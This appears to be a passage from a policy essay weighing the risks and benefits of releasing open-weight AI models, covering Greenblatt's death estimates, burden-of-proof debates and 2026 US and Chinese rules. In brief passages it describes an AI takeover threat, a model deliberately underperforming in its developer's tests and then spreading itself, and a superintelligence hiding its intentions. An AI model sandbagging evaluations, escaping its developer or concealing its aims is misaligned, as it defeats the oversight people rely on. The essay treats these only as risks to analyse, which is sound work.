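| Existing defences | Layers of security, and rewards for people who report flaws | A contract, and perhaps a second provider |
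| Marginal risk | No known case of criminals succeeding with an open model | Extra harm because this model is closed, given the open models that exist |
| Ease of new defences | Defenders can search for flaws with models too | Notice periods, or a tested open model in reserve |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better access and invest in using it | Other providers have room for new customers |

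In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk in the misuse column to be low. They said this judgment assumed that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders. GLM-5.3 can now build complete exploits without human help, so anyone using the framework today would have to reconsider that assumption. The answer for the hospital could change just as quickly if good open models disappeared or providers began to cut off customers more often.

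NTIA applied the same test to risks and benefits but left the burden of proof on those who wanted restrictions. It found too little evidence to conclude either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be, though it is much harder to show that they never will be warranted than that they are not warranted now. In practice, developers could keep publishing model weights. NTIA (2024) announced the report as advice in support of making powerful models widely available, which is more definite than the report itself.

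Waiting for evidence is risky when a release is permanent. NTIA acknowledged that proof of danger might arrive only after a developer had published the dangerous model. It proposed watching the leading closed models, because open ones would probably have similar abilities within months or years. This can work if officials test the closed models promptly and can act before an open model catches up.

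President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order in January 2025, and by that July no enforceable American rules dealt specifically with open-weight models, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Some of the evidence NTIA wanted has since appeared. NTIA had asked the government to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones, and in 2026 CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on cyber tasks.

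*Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should openly release a model only when they have credible evidence that the risks can be managed, and warns that the lack of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety. The warning is reasonable, but it applies to withholding too. Nobody has yet used a private model to seize control of a country, but that is equally weak evidence that concentrated power is safe.

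Where the burden of proof falls can decide whether a model is released. For example, an assessor might think there is a 60% chance that publishing a model would do more harm than good. If a government must be 90% sure of harm before it restricts a model, the developer is free to publish. If the developer must instead be 90% sure that publishing does more good than harm, it must withhold the model. The two rules lead to opposite decisions for any estimate between 10% and 90%.

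Tse and colleagues apply a stricter standard of evidence to loss of control (AI systems escaping human direction) than to the benefits of release. They leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse, but they list wider innovation and a smaller digital divide as benefits without asking for comparable evidence. This favours release, which suits Z.AI, the company that helped write the framework.

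Other parts of the framework favour withholding. Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones by risk. They want developers to set lower danger thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, since users can remove an open model's safeguards. If a model crosses a red line, the developer should suspend its release. The benefits of release can affect this result indirectly, because Tse and colleagues also consider how well society could absorb the harm, and open models can strengthen society's defences. But once a model is in the red zone, its developer does not have to consider the downsides of withholding it.

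The International AI Safety Report does not set a burden of proof, so governments that use it still have to decide how much evidence is enough. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* describes it as a summary of evidence by more than 100 experts that makes no specific policy recommendations.

Public consultation can't settle that either. NTIA received 332 comments, and the commenters who discussed the marginal approach generally agreed with it. But they chose to write in, so their views may not represent the public or experts as a whole.

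### Greenblatt's estimate of deaths

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt considers models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is an average over many possible futures, most of which contain no successful attack.

Greenblatt compares release with a world where no such model is open and closed models have good safeguards against this kind of misuse. Release would add fewer deaths if terrorists could get the same help from a poorly protected hosted model, and he doubted that the safeguards companies used in 2025 were good enough.

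Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed about 30 million people. He thinks open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". But 0.1% of 30 million is 30,000 expected deaths a year. To reach 100,000 a year from COVID-sized pandemics alone, the added chance would have to be about 0.33% a year.

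Other harms could account for the difference. Greenblatt notes that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning a few extreme events make up much of the expected total. If open models also added, to use invented numbers, a 0.01% yearly chance of a pandemic that killed 700 million people, that would add 70,000 expected deaths and bring the total to 100,000. One attack might also inspire others. Greenblatt says his figure is very uncertain and that he understands it to be similar to relevant experts' estimates, but he doesn't show how he calculated it.

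He also converts the deaths into money. At $1 million to $10 million a life, 100,000 deaths cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, or roughly 0.1% to 1% of the world economy. He doubts that open weights would bring that much more economic benefit than selling hosted access to the same models. *Beyond the Binary* cites a larger figure, 2.2%, for open-source software, but that figure doesn't address his doubt because it isn't a comparison with hosted access.

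### The break-even calculation

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks the benefits of releasing such models probably outweigh the harms, because he sees a much larger danger that future AI systems could take control from humanity. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and the expected death toll from AI, through takeover and other causes, at perhaps 20% of people. With a world population of 8 billion, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths.

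He argues that open weights reduce this danger by helping safety researchers outside the companies and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. The reduction needed to justify one year's deaths from release is tiny:

*break-even reduction = 100,000 ÷ 1,600,000,000 = 0.00625%, or 1 part in 16,000*

If the expected share of people killed were 20% without release, it would have to fall only to 19.99875%. To offset five years of deaths at the same rate, expected deaths would have to fall by about 0.03%. If safety research affected only half of the 1.6 billion deaths, the percentage reduction in that half would have to be twice as large.

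The result depends heavily on how dangerous one thinks advanced AI is.

| Expected share of people killed by AI | Expected deaths | Reduction needed to offset 100,000 deaths | Reduction needed to offset 30,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Greenblatt) | 1.6 billion | 0.006% | 0.002% |
| 1% | 80 million | 0.125% | 0.04% |
| 0.01% | 800,000 | 12.5% | 3.75% |

Someone who shares Greenblatt's fears needs to believe only that open weights help a little, but someone who thinks AI will kill 0.01% of people would need to believe that open weights prevent an eighth of those deaths, which is much harder to accept.

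A low threshold is a weaker argument for release than it looks, because release could raise the danger instead of lowering it. Greenblatt says that open weights may help outside researchers make AI more powerful, which he considers probably bad. If release raised the danger by 1 part in 16,000, it would add another 100,000 expected deaths to those from biological weapons. Nobody has measured an effect that small in either direction, so the calculation rests on Greenblatt's judgement that outside research and public awareness matter more.

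### Why he does not advocate release

Greenblatt refuses to campaign for releasing these models because the deaths would be a great harm and the benefits are uncertain. He calls such a release a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial, legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, decides on it.

He also advises people who mainly fear an AI takeover not to campaign against release. He thinks release probably helps them, and that opposing it would make them enemies among the many supporters of open models. But he wants them to hold companies to their existing safety promises and to criticise poor testing.

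Several measures could lower the death toll without giving up the benefits. Greenblatt guesses that removing virology from a model's training data might cut the risk to a half or a third, which would reduce his estimate to between 33,000 and 50,000 deaths a year. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA could also screen orders and check their customers' identities. He thinks much better screening could eliminate most of the risk from models at this level.

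His view reverses for more capable models. He thinks open weights will probably be harmful once models can speed up AI research significantly, perhaps by making algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, or can copy themselves and survive without human help. He thinks releasing models that speed up research into new biological weapons would probably be harmful too, though he is less certain. He also opposes any release that would reveal important new techniques to competitors. If researchers largely solved the problem of keeping AI under control, he might favour releasing even very capable models.

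Greenblatt guessed that large companies and governments would probably not want to publish models that capable, so campaigners need not focus on preventing it. Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 gives some reason to doubt this, because it shows that at least one developer will publish a model with dangerous hacking skills close to those of the best closed models, though hacking is a different ability from AI research.

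### Objections in the replies

Some readers who replied to Greenblatt's post disputed the number of deaths. One pointed out that terrorists already ignore many cheap ways to kill large numbers of people, citing a contest in which Schneier collected ideas for such attacks. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but answered that a handful of slightly competent attempts would be enough to produce the low probabilities he was using. Another reader thought his 0.1% was too low.

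A reader from outside the field was suspicious of warnings that open models mean mass death when they came from AI companies and employees with large shareholdings. That financial interest is a good reason to want independent tests, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. The complaint also doesn't fit Greenblatt's conclusion well, since he argued against campaigning to keep these models closed.

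Other replies questioned whether release lowers the risk of a takeover at all. One reader suggested that pandemics make societies more reactive, so a wave of biological attacks could damage people's judgement when they needed it to manage advanced AI. The same reader worried about countries such as North Korea, which probably can't build a leading model from scratch but might be able to retrain one. In another reader's scenario, a dangerous model deliberately does badly in its developer's tests, the developer publishes it, and it then spreads by itself.

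None of these replies included a probability. But Greenblatt's break-even point is so low that even a very unlikely scenario matters. If release added a 1 in 80,000 chance of an event that killed everyone, that alone would add 100,000 expected deaths.

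## Should withholding be the default?

Greenblatt's calculation depends on effects too small for anyone to measure, and other release decisions have similar gaps in evidence. Developers and governments therefore need a default for when the evidence doesn't settle the question. The main argument for withholding by default is that developers can release withheld weights later but can't recall published ones.

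### The value of waiting

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer estimates a 60% chance that publishing a model would do 10 units of net good and a 40% chance that it would do 12 units of net harm. Publishing now would do 1.2 units of net good on average (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12), so if the developer had to decide once and for all, it should publish.

Now suppose the developer can wait until it knows which case it is in. It will then publish only if the model does good, so waiting is worth 6 units (0.6 × 10) minus any losses from the delay. Waiting is better than publishing immediately as long as those losses are less than 4.8 units. Economists call this gain option value, because the developer keeps a choice that publishing would remove.

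Developers can rarely be certain whether a model is harmful. If their tests are right 80% of the time, they will still release some harmful models and withhold some good ones, so waiting for test results is worth less than it would be if the tests were always right.

| What the developer learns by waiting (invented numbers) | Value of waiting, before its cost | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
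| Whether the model does good or harm | 6 | 4.8 |
| A test result that is right 80% of the time | 3.84 | 2.64 |
| Nothing | 1.2 | 0 |

In this example, a test that is right less than about 56% of the time is useless, because the developer should publish even after a bad result. Waiting has only downsides if the developer learns nothing from it.

The argument therefore supports a delay that the developer uses to gather evidence. OpenAI used its nine months with GPT-2 to look for misuse and survey readers, and Z.ai used two weeks to finish its security assessments of GLM-5.3. Selling hosted access in the meantime reduces the disadvantages of waiting, since most customers can already use the model. But hosted access reveals little about what people would do without the provider's safeguards, so the developer also has to attack its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

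A company that earns money from hosted access has a reason to keep waiting after it has learned enough. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving American AI companies the protection from competition law that they want so that they can cooperate against security threats. In return, the companies would publish capable open models on a predictable schedule, once each model passes an independent risk evaluation. The think tank admits that the models would have to be strong enough to beat Chinese ones yet safe enough to publish, which leaves a narrow range.

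### When withholding is hard to reverse too

The calculation treats release as the only permanent step. If customers build their software around hosted models during the delay, an open model released later may do less good. A group that used exclusive access to seize power would not let others choose to release the weights later.

Ordinary lock-in has to be severe to change the answer. In the example with full information, waiting is still better if a good model is worth more than 2 units when the developer publishes it (0.6 × 2 = 1.2), so lock-in would have to destroy more than 8 of the original 10 units. That seems unlikely over a few months, at least for customers like Vercel's, who moved about half of their tokens from closed to open models between April and August 2026.

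Concentrated power is different because the possible loss is so large. If waiting adds a 1% chance of losing 500 units, the expected loss is 5 units, and the developer should publish now. But if publishing a harmful model also carries a small chance of a catastrophe on that scale, waiting can again be the better choice. The decision then depends on very small probabilities that nobody knows how to estimate.

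The precautionary principle is meant for such cases. In the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio summit on the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions require anyone who wants to do something risky to prove first that it is safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. Taken literally, they would forbid both publishing a model and withholding it. He thought the principle seems to give clear answers only because people notice some risks and overlook others. Wiener's case for counting countervailing risks rests on a similar objection.

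This objection is much weaker against the Rio version, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction. Sunstein also accepted that it can be worth giving something up to avoid an irreversible harm, which is the reasoning in the example of waiting.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), drawing on the work of John Rawls. Decision-makers should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin, but only if:

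- they have no reliable probabilities;
- they care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes they cannot accept.

Gardiner adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, since anyone can imagine a disaster that might follow from any choice.

A model that might help amateurs start a pandemic comes close to meeting these conditions. Estimates such as Greenblatt's are educated guesses, most users would get much of the benefit from hosted access, and the worst outcome is unacceptable. The second condition fails for users without a provider they trust, because an open model offers them far more than hosted access does.

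Withholding also has an unacceptable worst outcome if a few people could use the model to take over a country. Maximin favours withholding only if that outcome is less bad than a pandemic or isn't realistic. A takeover is less realistic when several competing companies sell access to similar models than when one company keeps the strongest model for itself. Gardiner's principle therefore gives some support to selling hosted access to a dangerous model while keeping its weights private. It gives much less support to withholding the model from everyone, and none to withholding a model whose only added danger is that it writes slightly better scam emails.

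### Who should have to prove what

The AI Frontiers essay of August 2025 puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict open models. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that they can't reduce in a less costly way. It also argues that an estimate of harm should meet a minimum standard of confidence before it justifies a restriction.

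The essay points out that others besides developers can prevent harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, and companies that sell synthetic DNA can refuse dangerous orders. It also accepts that governments could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release and a written explanation of the decision. An open default can therefore include a delay for testing.

Its weakness is that it holds the two groups of risks to different standards. It dismisses "speculative projections" of misuse, but its own warning of "digital feudalism", in which everyone rents AI from a few companies, is also a projection. The essay also relied on the claim that the best models of 2025 gave criminals only a negligible advantage, which has been much harder to defend for hacking since GLM-5.3.

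In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue from national security, comparing dangerous weights to a published recipe for a biological weapon, which anyone could use indefinitely. They suggest that publishing a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing it, because terrorists are much more likely than governments to use such weapons.

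They suggest that countries agree to ban the release of models above certain capability thresholds, such as matching an expert virologist. Release could remain the default for models below the threshold, but no amount of ordinary benefit would justify releasing a model above it. This is close to what Gardiner's principle implies, but someone still has to show whether a model exceeds the threshold. A model may exceed it on written tests yet give a novice very little help in a laboratory.

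Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter dated 24 July, favours an open default. It concedes that nobody can control weights after release, but opposes "premature restrictions" and calls for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". It adds that a few closed models create single points of failure. Requiring demonstrated harm is reasonable for a product that its maker can recall, but with published weights the proof can come too late, as NTIA acknowledged.

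Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, had more than 270 signatories by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Signing did not commit any of them to publish anything, so OpenAI and Google could oppose restrictions and still keep their strongest models closed.

Forlini (2026) argues in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that everyone speaking against a ban had a business reason to do so. She points to Nvidia, which sells chips, and Replit, which builds programming tools on other companies' models and would like cheaper ones. OpenAI may worry about the government deciding which models companies can offer. Microsoft and Google also sell access to open models, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

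Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign. In Anthropic's response, published on 27 July, Dario Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese open models would not stop criminals, because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

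Amodei is more worried about authoritarian governments building the most powerful AI, which they could do in secret without publishing any weights. He wants stricter controls on chip exports to China and action against large-scale distillation. He also wants mandatory safety tests for powerful models. He says these would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part.

Anthropic has a large business to protect, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, according to Axios. Limits on chips and distillation would slow some of its cheapest competitors even without a ban on open weights. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, although OpenAI had signed the letter. Amodei denies ever seeking a ban on open weights, which is consistent with the report if Anthropic was asking for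 something narrower.

A law that requires testing also has to specify what happens when the results are unclear. A draft bill from Anthropic gives one answer, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, which relays an October 2026 Politico report. The government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer. The Commerce Department would have to bring the case before a federal judge.

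This puts a heavy burden on the government. It suits hosted models better than open ones, because a judge can order a hosted model switched off when the danger becomes imminent. With an open model, the government would have to prove imminent danger before anyone outside the company had used the weights, since a later order could not recall them.

### Waiting for the first harms

The blogger Scott Alexander worries about AI taking over but opposes campaigning against open weights now. In his August 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he argues that the public resents preparing for disasters but reacts strongly once they begin. He concludes that campaigners should demand action in advance only where waiting for the first harms would be too late.

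He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI meets that test, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was ready. He thinks criminal hacking doesn't, because if open models cause billions of dollars in damage, he expects governments to panic and ban them long before the internet collapses. If defenders cope, the world keeps the benefits of AI that people can own.

Biological attacks are the hardest case for his argument. He notes that the median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list killed no one. He also expects AI to make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them 1,000 times as deadly, so a small attack would give warning of a large one.

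Alexander himself raises the main objection, which is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt one between those two points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attempts occur at random once every five years on average, and that AI takes two years to get from the first point to the second. The chance of no attempt in that time is about 67%. Alexander replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly. If AI tripled the rate of attempts, the chance of no attempt, and so no warning, would still be about 30%, which is high when the risk is a pandemic. He adds that hacking alone would probably alarm the public enough.

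Events since August have given that last claim little support. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, in October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. The United States had still not restricted Chinese open models when Reuters reported on the issue in November. Governments evidently don't ban open models at the first sign of misuse, though these attacks may have been too small to count as the shock Alexander has in mind.

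A ban after the first serious attack would also leave every already published model in circulation. Alexander's approach works only if those models are much less dangerous than the ones the ban would stop. His argument is mostly about how campaigners should use their political influence. A developer with a dangerous unpublished model can delay its release without winning over the public, so the argument gives the developer little reason to publish.

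### What governments had decided by December 2026

The United States has made review before release voluntary and left open models out of it. President Trump's executive order of 2 June told agencies to create a framework under which developers can give the government early access to their most advanced models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order rules out using the framework to require licences, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

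On 4 August, White House officials told American AI companies that the framework would not cover open-weight models. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reported that the exclusion applied "at least for now". The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* calls the exclusion a setback for Amodei. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

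The government is reviewing closed models, which a provider could withdraw, but exempting open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released. This approach is partly defensible because closed models can give early warning about open ones, as NTIA noted. Officials can also download an open model and test it after release, as CAISI did with GLM-5.3, but by then the results can't affect the decision to publish.

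Officials have been more concerned about where open models come from. In November the administration was considering whether to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report in Hindustan Times. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in customer service. Disclosure might discourage companies from relying on Chinese models, but it would not stop criminals from using them.

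Members of Congress have proposed stronger measures:

- Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
- Another bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that month.
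- The CHINA FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would keep Chinese open models off government devices and stop agencies buying software that relies on them.
- The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require developers to let the National Security Agency (NSA) review certain powerful models before release.

The last of these would allow deployment by default if the government missed its review deadline, MeriTalk reports. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before deployment. The deadline limits delay, but a slow or understaffed review would end in deployment, which would be permanent for an open model.

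Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November and will take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, say it is still unclear what AI legislation they will pursue. One Democrat, Lori Trahan, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models. Industry groups are still lobbying for open weights. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reports that the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across the economy.

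China has promoted open models while preparing to control the strongest. President Xi Jinping called in July for both open-source AI and secure, controllable AI. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance the two. He noted that open release helps Chinese companies that lack the chips to serve every customer themselves. He thought cyberattacks on Chinese interests might lead to a clampdown, but doubted that fear of dissidents would, since the state already monitors the internet closely.

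On 16 October, China's Commerce Ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its export-control list. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that the restrictions would cover the weights of some of the strongest models, including those with at least 2 trillion parameters or a world top-ten ranking. The article says these thresholds apply to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, instead treats training on such data and meeting a threshold as separate grounds for control, which would cover more models.

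The ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public and promises simpler procedures, such as automatic licences, for other open-source exports. The restrictions would also exclude some hosted services, so China could let foreigners use a model while withholding its weights.

Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This requirement took effect immediately, although the public could comment on the plan until 15 November. It applies when a company sells or licenses the technology abroad or transfers control of it to a foreign owner, and the ministry can add other cases. It is less clear when posting weights online counts as an export.

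Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Tencent reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Removing a dangerous ability may be better than either publishing the original model or withholding it, if users can't easily train the ability back in.

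Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is showing it can cut off the supply of open models, though it isn't doing so now. Start-ups and research institutions abroad chose Chinese models partly to avoid depending on Silicon Valley. They can keep the models they have downloaded, but future releases depend on the Chinese government's permission.
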